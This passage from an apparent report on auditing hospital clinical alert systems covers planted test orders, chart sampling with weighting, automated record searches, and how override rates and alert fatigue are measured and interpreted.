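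The list of missed drugs is also useful, because repeated misses of the same drug may have a cause that developers can fix without changing a threshold. The model most often missed the nausea drug ondansetron (4 cases) and spironolactone (3 cases).

One pharmacist set the reference standard in this study, so any conflict that both the pharmacist and the model missed counts as a correct negative. If both missed 20 conflicts, the true sensitivity would be 63%, but the NPV would still be 99.94%. Because the NPV changes so little when cases are missed, it cannot show that a system is safe.

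### Planting test orders

An auditor who enters a dangerous order for an invented patient knows in advance that the system ought to send a warning. The best-known test of this kind comes from the Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit that large employers founded to press hospitals on safety. It tests order-entry systems, in which doctors prescribe by computer, and nearly 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024. Most of the alerts it checks are rule-based, but the method would work for any system that warns prescribers. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) set out the procedure:

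1. Staff enter 9 to 13 invented patients into the live record system, or an exact copy of it, with their ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results.
2. A prescriber who routinely orders medicines enters the test orders. A pharmacist or an informatics specialist may not do this. If alert settings differ between groups of prescribers, the hospital has to test the lowest level of checking.
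3. The prescriber writes down each warning that appears, including passive ones such as coloured flags. Warnings that go only to a pharmacist do not count, and neither does information that the prescriber must click to see.
4. Some of the orders are harmless. If the hospital reports warnings on too many of these, the result is invalid.
5. Staff submit the answers within a time limit, and the tool calculates the share of unsafe orders that triggered the right warning.

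Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. Almost all the test orders came from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The mean score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the average hospital still gave no proper warning for about a third of the unsafe orders. In 2018, hospitals caught 98% of orders that conflicted with an allergy but only 33% of those that conflicted with a diagnosis. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812, so part of the rise in scores may be due to a change in which hospitals took it.

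The Leapfrog Group's current standard requires a hospital to enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders by computer and receive alerts on at least 60% of the serious test errors, according to the group's *Factsheet* (2026). The share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to its *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). This is progress, but a hospital can pass while missing 40% of the serious test errors. Participation is also voluntary, and Classen and colleagues think the hospitals that take part probably care more about safety than the rest.

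A low score often results from local settings. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug-checking rules, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. The full product caught every order that could kill a patient, while the hospitals caught 81% of them on average. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which benefits if low scores are blamed on hospitals' settings. But similar gaps appeared in 2024 between hospitals in the same health system that used the same record software and rules. In one system of 16 hospitals, scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

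A hospital could raise its score by switching on more alerts, and the test's harmless orders would reveal the excess only if it were extreme. The score therefore has to be read alongside the alert burden. The link between scores and harm is also uncertain. Co and colleagues cite a study in which each 5% increase in the score was associated with 43% fewer preventable injuries from drugs. If the higher scores alone caused that reduction, the rise from 54% to 66% would have prevented about three quarters of such injuries, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with high scores probably also prevent injuries in other ways.

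Planted orders also test the system under unusually good conditions, because staff have just entered the invented patients' details carefully, while real records are messier. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus often lack the data they need. Similarly, a hospital can catch 98% of planted allergy conflicts and still miss conflicts in real patients whose allergies are recorded only in free text.

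Co and colleagues recommend testing AI tools for medication orders in a similar way at least once a year, and perhaps more often, because the tools' performance can drift as local data change. The Korean anticoagulant system would get no credit under Leapfrog's rules because it sends its warnings to a pharmacist, so a hospital would have to count pharmacists' alerts as well. For a model with a threshold, testers could also raise a dose or lower an invented patient's kidney function in small steps to see where the alert begins to fire. Inventing a convincing patient is harder for a sepsis model, which needs hours of consistent vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes.

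### Working back from harm

Auditors can start from patients who came to harm and check whether an alert fired in time. They find these patients through incident reports, in which staff describe something that went wrong, or through triggers, which are clues in the record that suggest harm, such as an order for a drug that reverses an anticoagulant. For a model that predicts deterioration, the hospital's list of cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care is a good source.

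Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, advises hospitals to carry out a root cause analysis whenever a system fails to warn of an error, in Becker’s Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?*. For an AI alert, the auditors need the patient's scores over time, the data the model had at each moment, and the alert log. These usually point to one of four causes:

- **The score came close to the threshold but stayed below it.** A lower threshold might have caught this patient.
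- **The score was low throughout.** The model did not recognise the problem, or it lacked the data, as with the Michigan sepsis patients who had no blood count yet. Lowering the threshold helps little here.
- **The score was high enough but no alert went out.** The software failed, or a silent period after an earlier alert was still running.
- **The alert went out but nobody acted on it.** The model detected the case, so the hospital should look at who received the alert and how.

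*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, quotes a 2016 study that found signs of widespread malfunctions in decision support and judged existing checks inadequate to catch them before they reach users. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, including alerts that failed to fire. A common cause was that lists of the routes by which a patient can take a drug wrongly included routes that deliver little of it to the bloodstream. A rule could then treat an eye drop like a tablet and send no reminder that the tablet was missing.

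Audits that start from harm focus on the most serious misses, but they find only a fraction of all misses. If 30 of the 80 missed patients in the invented hospital end up in intensive care, a review of transfers can find only those 30. Medication errors are even harder to find this way because most leave no visible injury. The American drug regulator receives more than 100,000 reports of suspected medication errors a year, and *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* notes that the true number is probably much higher. *Better medicine through machine learning* says that triggers and event audits take time and money, miss some events and produce false leads.

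Hindsight is also a problem, because a reviewer who knows that a patient bled will tend to find the warning signs obvious. Auditors also can't tell from the harmed patients alone how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused, because many patients with the same score came to no harm. To estimate that number, they have to look at patients who had no alert, whether or not they were harmed.

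### Reviewing charts without an alert

The invented hospital has 9,500 admissions without an alert, and 80 of them (0.84%) are missed cases. If auditors review 300 of these charts at random, they should expect to find about 2.5 missed cases, and they have about an 8% chance of finding none.

An audit can find no missed cases even when the hospital has many. If a random sample of n charts contains none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 300 charts the limit is 1%, or 95 missed cases among 9,500 admissions. With 120 cases caught, the sensitivity could be as low as 120/215, or 56%. If the auditors instead find 3 missed cases in the 300 charts, the whole hospital could have about 20 to 275, and the sensitivity could be between 30% and 86%.

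*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) shows how much easier it is to audit for missed cases when problems are common. The researchers tested a language model that reviews patients' medicines in the British health service. Their sample included a random group of patients who had tested negative on a set of indicators, 95 of whom had usable data. The model flagged 51 of them, and clinicians confirmed a problem in 46. Clinicians found no problem in the 44 unflagged patients. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 7% among unflagged patients, but 7% of 44 is only 3 patients, so the sensitivity in this group is probably at least 94%. In the invented hospital, where 2% of admissions are real cases, a miss rate of 1% among unflagged patients would nearly double the number of real cases.

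Auditors often review every alert but only some of the unflagged charts, and they can easily combine the two sets of results wrongly. In the invented hospital, they would find 120 real cases among the 500 alerts and, on average, 2.5 among 300 other charts. Calculating sensitivity from the reviewed charts alone would give 98% instead of 60%. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) warns against this error. Its method requires auditors to decide in advance how to choose the unflagged charts. Each of the 300 charts then represents about 32 admissions, so the 2.5 cases become an estimate of 80.

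The same 300 reviews reveal more if auditors choose more charts from patients whose scores were just below the threshold. Suppose the missed cases in the invented hospital fall into three bands:

| Score | Admissions without an alert | Missed cases | Charts reviewed | Missed cases the review should find | Admissions each chart represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 40 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
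| Middle | 2,000 | 25 | 100 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Low | 7,000 | 15 | 100 | 0.2 | 70 |

The auditors can now expect to find 9 or 10 missed cases instead of 2 or 3. They must then multiply each case by the number of admissions its chart represents. This gives 40 missed cases in the top band (8 × 5), 25 in the middle band and 15 in the low band, for a total of 80. Without this weighting, the hospital would appear to have about 300 missed cases.

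The standard error of the estimated total, the typical size of the error due to chance, falls only from about 49 missed cases to 41, because most of the uncertainty comes from the low band. Even if auditors found no missed cases in 100 charts from that band, it could still contain up to about 210. Each one they did find would add 70 to the estimate. The main advantage is a much better estimate for the band just below the threshold, which contains the patients who would trigger alerts if the threshold were slightly lower.

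A hospital that reviews only that band will miss the patients whose risk the model failed to detect at all. Auditors can also group charts by evidence other than the score. For example, they could put low-scoring patients who later received antibiotics or moved to intensive care in a separate group and review a larger share of those charts.

*A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) describes a procedure that groups charts by sources of evidence and samples them in several waves, so auditors can use early results to plan later waves. To save time, the procedure also searches the notes for relevant medical terms and treats charts with none of these terms as true negatives. This can wrongly rule out a patient whose doctor used wording that the software does not recognise. If the alert model also reads the notes, as the San Diego system does, the same wording could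 cause the model to miss the patient and the audit to miss the error. Auditors should therefore read a few of the ruled-out charts in full.

### Searching the records automatically

A computer search can cover every admission, which no chart review can. It works in four steps:

1. Clinicians define a situation in which an alert ought to have fired, such as a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear in a patient with severe kidney disease.
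2. Software finds every example in the records.
3. It compares these with the alert log and lists the ones without an alert.
4. Clinicians review the list, or a sample of it, and decide which were real and serious.

The definition of a missed risk must not depend on the alert system's own logic. A hospital can rerun the model on stored data and check that each score above the threshold produced an alert. This is a good way to find software failures, but it cannot find at-risk patients to whom the model gave a low score.

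*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* reviews ways to find orders that clinicians entered for the wrong patient. A common method is to look for orders that a clinician cancels within minutes and then enters for another patient. This finds unreported errors, but only those the clinician noticed and corrected quickly.

A second model can also search for missed risks. In a study summarised in *Better medicine through machine learning*, Gordon Schiff and colleagues checked alerts from MedAware, which flags unusual prescriptions, against patients' charts. Three quarters of the alerts were valid, and three quarters of those were clinically useful. Just over half of all the alerts were therefore valid and useful, a far higher share than reading charts at random would find. However, a search for unusual prescriptions will miss an error that many doctors at the hospital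 make.

Other searches look for a sudden change in the number of alerts. If an alert that normally fires 40 times a day fires twice, something has probably broken. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes earlier work that applied six statistical methods to four decision support systems with known malfunctions. All six could detect such malfunctions. This approach suits alerts that once worked, because a rule that has never worked shows no sudden drop. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes that can cause malfunctions, including new clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and hospital policies, so it makes sense to check the counts after each one.

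A similar-looking method from Heidelberg University Hospital estimates how often doctors accept the alerts they are shown. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) calls an alert "absent" if it was displayed and then disappeared while the prescription continued, for example because a doctor had reduced the dose. The hospital's passive alerts need no response, so the study uses their disappearance as a sign that the doctor accepted them. Of 11,428 alerts, 56% became absent. None of these were missed cases, because every alert had fired. Bittmann and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the alert or something else led to the change.

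An automatic audit can miss the same risks as the alerts it checks if both use the same data fields. Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, tested rule-based alerts for anticoagulant doses in clinics at the University of Michigan. Some doctors chose a tablet strength from a list and then typed the actual dose as text, such as half a tablet twice daily. The alert software could not read the text, so some alerts fired wrongly and others never fired. In a manual chart review, the team found that 16 of 243 alerts were false for this reason, but they checked only for false alarms and did not count the missing alerts.

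### How alerts distort later audits

The more harm an alert prevents, the less accurate it can appear in an audit. Suppose that treatment after an alert prevents the serious event in 40 of the 120 patients whom the invented hospital correctly flagged. The records would then contain only 80 events among the 500 alerts, so the PPV would appear to be 16% instead of 24%. With the 80 missed cases unchanged, the sensitivity would appear to be 50% instead of 60%. A hospital that raised the threshold in response could remove the alerts that were helping most.

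Closer attention to flagged patients can instead make sensitivity look too high, because patients without an alert may never have the tests that would reveal sepsis. If 30 of the 80 missed cases go undiagnosed, sensitivity appears to be 71%. If both distortions occur together, it appears to be 62%, which is close to the true figure only because the two errors happen to roughly cancel out.

Auditors can limit both problems by asking whether the patient was at serious risk at the time of the alert, not only what happened later. This requires the record as it stood then. Reviewers should also judge flagged and unflagged charts by the same standard, without knowing which patients had an alert. If a patient never had the necessary tests, even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell whether the patient was at serious risk. Auditors can also use results from a silent trial as a comparison.

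Medication alerts present a simpler version of the problem. If a doctor corrects a dose after a warning, the final order is correct and the warning looks unnecessary. Smith and colleagues found that their record system did not store the original order in these cases. Doctors changed the prescription in 34% of cases with an alert, so auditors most needed the orders that were missing. The team changed the software to save each order when it triggered an alert. Any hospital that plans to audit its alerts should check before launch that its system saves the original orders, because it cannot recover them afterwards.

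Reviewers also disagree with one another. In one group of clinicians who judged alerts for *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, pairs agreed on the first question in only 61% to 73% of cases. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.23 to 0.45.

Such disagreement especially distorts the estimate when missed cases are rare. If a reviewer wrongly reports a missed case in 1% of the charts that have none, a sample of 300 will yield about 3 false cases in addition to the 2.5 real ones, more than doubling the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent missed case and also reread some of the charts that the first reviewer passed, since otherwise the second review can only lower the count.

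### Grading severity and reopening the threshold

Auditors should grade each missed case by severity, because a simple count gives a mild rash the same weight as a fatal bleed. It helps to record the harm the patient suffered separately from the harm the error could plausibly have caused, because a dangerous order may do no damage if a nurse happens to notice it. Auditors should also record whether treatment had already begun, since an alert would then have added little.

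Grading can be difficult even with a full chart. Botero-Aguirre and García-Rivera cite studies in which up to 90% of recorded penicillin allergies proved wrong when doctors tested the patients. Some of the 25 conflicts that their model missed may therefore have been harmless. Auditors can grade by the recorded reaction, ranking breathing difficulty above a rash, but they cannot confirm the allergy from the chart.

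A team should reconsider its threshold when the audit results contradict the ratio of false alerts to real cases that it used to set the threshold. For example, a team might accept 19 false alerts for each real case, which implies a threshold of 5% risk. If the audit finds that 40 of 500 patients (8%) in the band just below the threshold were missed cases, alerting on the whole band would catch those 40 and add 460 false alerts, or 11.5 per case. That is fewer than the 19 the team accepts, so the threshold is too high. If alerting on the middle band would add 79 false alerts per case, the team should not lower the threshold that far.

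If auditors find 8 missed cases in 100 charts from the top band, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 15%, and the lower end of that range would not justify lowering the threshold. They could review another 200 charts from the band before deciding. If the rate stayed at 8%, the range would narrow to about 5% to 12%, and the case for a lower threshold would be much stronger.

The conclusion can reverse if many of the missed patients were already receiving treatment. If half of the 40 missed patients in the top band were, an alert could have helped only 20 of the 500, or 4%. There would be 24 alerts without benefit for each useful one, so the team should leave the threshold where it is.

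A hospital should investigate even a single death, but it should lower the threshold only if the patient's score was close to the current one and the benefit of the extra alerts would outweigh their burden. Between audits, the hospital can watch for signs that it needs another one. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of trials of kidney-related prescribing alerts, suggests three measures to guide threshold changes: the share of orders unsuitable for the patient's kidney function, patterns in overrides of high-risk alerts, and the number of serious medication-related events. The team should decide beforehand how large a change in any of these would prompt a review, and hospital policy should name who must then act.

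## Alert logs, interviews and incident reports: overrides and alert fatigue

An alert log typically records the time, the patient, the recipient, the trigger, the button the recipient pressed and any reason they picked from a list. A hospital can easily calculate its override rate from these entries, but the rate is hard to interpret because the log does not show whether the recipient read the alert or had a good reason to dismiss it. Most evidence on overrides comes from rule-based medication alerts, which hospitals have used for much longer than AI alerts.

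### What an override rate can show

At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, prescribers received 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Only 9.7% of the alerts were a definite match, meaning the prescribed drug was the one on the patient's allergy list. The rest fired for a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52%, they had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

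Most of these overrides were therefore probably reasonable. The researchers did not review charts to confirm this, and they assumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it. But the override rate hardly changed with the kind of alert:

| Kind of alert | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Prescribed drug is on the allergy list | 98.7% |
| Prescribed drug is in the same class as one on the list | 99.0% |
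| Patient has received the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record that the patient has received it | 98.8% |
| Recorded reaction could be life-threatening | 98.5% |
| Recorded reaction is milder | 98.9% |

If doctors had weighed each alert, they would probably have accepted noticeably more of those about life-threatening reactions. The similar acceptance rates across severity levels are better evidence of automatic clicking than the 98.9% figure. Doctors at the hospital also told the researchers that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, so the recorded reasons are unreliable. The most common reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but the log can't be used to check how many of the doctors who chose it took any precautions.

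An overridden alert can also have been useful. If a doctor reads a warning about potassium, orders a blood test and leaves the prescription alone, the log records an override, although the alert changed the patient's care. Some of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed in Australia valued alerts they usually dismissed, because the alerts made them think for a moment.

### Telling justified overrides from unjustified ones

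To find out how many overrides were justified, clinicians have to review a sample of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, describes a typical procedure:

1. The team writes criteria for each type of alert, based on earlier studies and local practice.
2. Two reviewers independently assess a random sample of overridden alerts.
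3. They first decide whether the software was right to show the alert under its own rules.
4. They then read the patient's record and decide whether the doctor was right to override it.
5. They discuss any disagreements, and a practising clinical pharmacist settles those that remain.

Steps 3 and 4 can have different answers. For example, the Erlangen kidney alert fired even when the doctor had already reduced the dose. A hospital that finds many such cases should change the rule, whereas unjustified overrides are a reason to look at the alert's design or the staff's workload or training.

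Written criteria can make the judgments fairly consistent. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerns drugs that can damage the kidneys, reviewers judged 300 overrides with a kappa of 0.93, close to perfect agreement. They knew the sample included doctors who overrode often, but not each doctor's override rate, which could have biased them.

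The share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely by type of alert. A summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, describes a hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. A single override rate for the whole hospital would not show this difference.

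*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68% of overrides of drug interaction alerts in American primary care were appropriate. The researchers sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure may not apply to other prescribers. The practices had also already screened out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of the rest, compared with about 1% of the allergy alerts in Alabama.

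Accepted alerts also need reviewing, because a low override rate can mean that doctors are following poor advice. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Korean researchers reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and judged only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382, including at least 154 that the researchers judged irrelevant.

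Unjustified overrides are more dangerous than justified ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review, describes a study that found 16.5 actual and potential injuries from drugs per 100 unjustified overrides and 2.7 per 100 justified ones. For kidney-related alerts, the figures were 30.8 and zero.

Counting harm alone would still mislead a hospital where most overrides are justified. If 100 of 1,000 overrides were unjustified, then at these rates about 16 injuries would follow the unjustified overrides and about 25 the justified ones. Many of those 25 might come from risks the doctor knowingly accepted because the patient needed the drug. Reviewers therefore have to judge the decision as well as the outcome.

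### Measures to track

Two studies show the kinds of figures a team can collect. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.6 million rule-based alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The alerts were drug warnings and reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

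The other study, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), examined an AI alert using two years of logs from five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, uses machine learning to detect sepsis. When it sends an alert, a doctor or other prescriber can open it, see the analysis and record whether the patient has sepsis.

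| Measure | Published example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per clinician | A median of about 4,200 reminders and 970 drug alerts a year (Ancker and colleagues) | The median hides the few people who receive far more |
| Repeats to the same clinician for the same patient | 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts within a year (Ancker and colleagues) | A repeat may be useful if the patient has changed |
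| Time to response | 53% of alerts evaluated within an hour and 73% within three (Henry and colleagues) | A quick response may come from experience or from not reading |
| Action taken | Prescribers confirmed sepsis in 38% of evaluated alerts (Henry and colleagues) | A confirmation does not prove that treatment followed |
| Unjustified overrides | 32% of sampled overrides by frequent overriders (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | The result depends on the sample and the criteria |
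| Harm after an override | 16.5 actual or potential injuries per 100 unjustified overrides (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*) | The patient's illness, or a risk the doctor accepted, may be the cause |

Orders and changed doses are better evidence of what clinicians did than the buttons they clicked in the alert. Auditors can also count warnings that remain unresolved at the end of a visit, as clinics in Kenya did with their "left in red" rate. In *From AUC to Action*, a letter about AI sepsis alerts in emergency departments, Kshatri (2026) recommends also tracking antibiotic use, in case the alerts lead to overtreatment, and deciding before launch what alert burden would make a hospital pause or retune the system.

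Prescribers can respond to most alerts and still dismiss many that are correct. In the Johns Hopkins logs, they evaluated 89% of the alerts, far more than in most earlier studies. Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 alerts that prescribers had evaluated within three hours, all for patients who turned out to have sepsis and needed at least four days of antibiotics, or received them until death or transfer. Prescribers dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). Dismissal was more likely when the patient was younger or lacked typical symptoms.

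Not all of those 712 dismissals were careless, since some patients may have shown too little evidence of sepsis at the time. The number of alerts was manageable, at about 43 a day across five hospitals, so overload seems unlikely to explain most of the dismissals. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI.

### Why clinicians stop responding

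Researchers infer alert fatigue when responses get worse as alerts increase, but the same pattern can have other causes. Clinicians may be correctly dismissing useless alerts, may have already answered the same alert, or may be too busy.

Much of the evidence from Alabama and Korea fits the explanation that clinicians override alerts because the alerts are useless. If this were the only reason, most overrides would be justified and the remedy would be to remove those alerts. A rise in unjustified overrides when there are more alerts is a stronger sign of fatigue. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of drug interaction alerts in which expert reviewers identified the inappropriate overrides. The only factor linked to those overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

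In the New York data, clinicians were also 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% would be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit, and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by a tenth for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

A clinician may dismiss a repeated alert out of consistency rather than from fatigue. When clinicians in New York overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. When they accepted it the first time, they still overrode 58% of the repeats. Many of the repeats in this second group were probably unnecessary, because the clinician had already dealt with the problem. Removing them would save time even if nobody was fatigued.

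The evidence on whether workload affects how clinicians respond to alerts is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits per year, but yearly counts don't show how busy a clinician was when an alert appeared. At Johns Hopkins, prescribers were more likely to dismiss correct sepsis alerts on evening and night shifts. They were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but a high number of admissions had no clear effect. Several junior doctors in Newton's study described fatigue that varied with ward rounds, night shifts and the number of unfinished tasks.

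Another theory is that people stop noticing an alert after seeing it for long enough. Ancker and colleagues tested this on six new reminders, and only one, for the flu vaccine, had acceptance that peaked early and then fell. Vaccinations elsewhere may explain the fall, since more patients had probably had one by later in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At Johns Hopkins, prescribers who had recently used the sepsis alert were more likely to respond to the next one, perhaps because those who liked the tool kept using it.

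The evidence that irrelevant and repeated alerts contribute to alert fatigue is therefore stronger than the evidence that workload or long exposure does. But all of these studies are observational, and clinicians who receive more alerts also tend to have sicker patients, for whom a standard reminder may be less suitable.

Newton and colleagues add that response times are hard to interpret. Some junior doctors recognised an alert from its title or colour and dismissed it quickly without feeling fatigued. Others found alerts tiring because they had to work hard to understand them. A fast click can therefore come from skill or inattention, and a slow one from care or confusion. The researchers recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as measuring their clicks.

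The interviews also revealed causes that a log would not show. New doctors learned from watching colleagues which alerts to skip. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume someone else would deal with it. The alerts also competed with pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages, so a hospital that counts only the alerts in its health record will underestimate how often clinicians are interrupted.

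### Finding the worst alerts

A few alerts can cause a large share of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, looked for them among about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023. It excluded drug interaction and drug allergy alerts. The method has three stages:

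1. **Screen.** The team lists the hospital's alerts and decides which to include.
2. **Identify.** It ranks alerts by number of overrides and plots each one over time. It also breaks the counts down by hospital, department and profession. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff then discusses why people override the top alerts, and focus groups investigate any alert that the panel cannot explain.
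3. **Correct.** The team decides which alerts to fix first and recommends changes to their triggers, display or recipients.

Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been firing at a steady rate, while the rate for the other three had risen sharply. Staff overrode these eleven alerts about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

The alert with the most overrides, about 300,000 in six months, prompted staff to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fired when doctors opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished, so they often could not yet act on it. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and it could fire because of an old diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. The Mayo Clinic panel blamed this alert's design, whereas clinicians at Vanderbilt had wanted to keep a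 suicide alert and retrain the staff who ignored it. The override rate alone would not have been enough to distinguish these two situations.

In April 2023, there was a sharp rise in an alert that warned nurses and doctors when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, but Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. Nurses at the hospital with most of the overrides also thought the task belonged to infection control staff, who had originally wanted only a list of such patients. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control.

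This method takes little extra work because it uses reports already built into the record system, but ranking alerts by number of overrides pushes common alerts to the top. A rare warning that staff wrongly dismiss five times a year will never reach the top of the list, and an alert that has stopped firing won't show up as a problem. The study does not report whether the recommended changes reduced fatigue or helped patients.

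Gunma University Hospital in Japan asked its doctors which alerts to remove. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 154 of 615 doctors and dentists, 150 of whom prescribed. Of these, 76% found the alerts useful and 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a serious error. But 81% said there were too many, and 55% sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. Doctors with strong feelings about alerts may have been more likely to reply.

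The hospital removed two of the three most disliked alerts. One notified doctors that they had prescribed a "powerful drug", and the other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs. Together they had fired about 13,000 times a month. The researchers say the hospital removed them in response to the survey, but their analysis dates the removal to January 2022 and the survey to February 2022.

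The team compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the change. The share of prescriptions with powerful drugs began to fall slightly, so the alert for those drugs had probably not been restraining doctors. The share with seven or more drugs rose by a statistically significant half a percentage point or so. According to the paper's summary, prescribing did not change significantly, but this rise suggests that the alert for seven or more drugs may have had a small effect. The team saw no harm to patients from the change. Because it ran only one survey, it could not measure whether doctors then paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

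### Reasons from interviews and surveys

Clinicians at Johns Hopkins trusted the sepsis system without understanding how it worked. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one community hospital in 2018 and 2019. Some wrongly believed that the model just checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits, like the hospital's previous rule-based alert. The interviewees cared less about how the system worked than about seeing it work on their own patients, hearing that colleagues or department heads supported it, and knowing that researchers had tested it on similar patients.

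All 20 preferred it to the rule-based alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. The developers had also set the new system to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, because doctors wanted something they could verify at the bedside. This probably made the alerts more believable, but it must have delayed some of them. A team that judges a threshold only by how early the warnings come could overlook this trade-off.

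Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania gave reasons for dismissing sepsis alerts in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), a study of six nurses and nine prescribers. One nurse complained about alerts that fire when a patient's heart rate rises during a walk with a physiotherapist. A prescriber admitted to often pressing "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen, because the alert showed only vital signs the team already knew about. Dismissals for either reason would be recorded as the same override in the log. Some clinicians thought that alerts would help inexperienced staff most, and nurses least because they can't order treatment.

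Pharmacists have different complaints. In *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction*, Omoto, Inagaki and colleagues (2026) surveyed 65 hospitals in Iwate Prefecture, Japan, and 41 replied. On a scale from 1 to 7, pharmacists gave their own alerts a median of 6 for usefulness to patient safety and 5 for overall satisfaction. But they gave only 2 to checks for drugs that a patient's disease rules out, and 2.5 to allergy checks. These two scores come from just 11 and 12 hospitals, respectively.

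Their reasons included too many alerts and disagreement between the alerts and their judgment. In some hospitals, the pharmacy system did not receive diagnoses or allergies from the main health record, so pharmacists had to type them in, which a different threshold would not fix. The survey collected opinions, not override rates, so it is only indirect evidence of alert fatigue.

### When staff trust the silence

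Staff can also rely on alerts too much. If they expect a warning whenever something is wrong, they may look less carefully when none appears. One clinician at Johns Hopkins feared that colleagues would let a tool tell them what to do "and stop assessing", and said they had seen it happen. Newton and colleagues suggest that busy doctors may accept accurate AI alerts as automatically as they now dismiss poor ones. Neither study measured how often staff rely on alerts too much.

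A good system still leaves many cases for staff to find. The Johns Hopkins system flagged 8,033 of 9,805 patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,772.

Suppose that without alerts, staff at the invented hospital would recognise 150 of the 200 serious events in time. With alerts, they respond to all 120 flagged patients. If they stay just as watchful, they also recognise 60 of the 80 patients without an alert, for a total of 180. If the absence of an alert makes them less watchful and they recognise only 30 of those 80, the total is 150, the same as without alerts. The alert's sensitivity and PPV would be the same in both cases.

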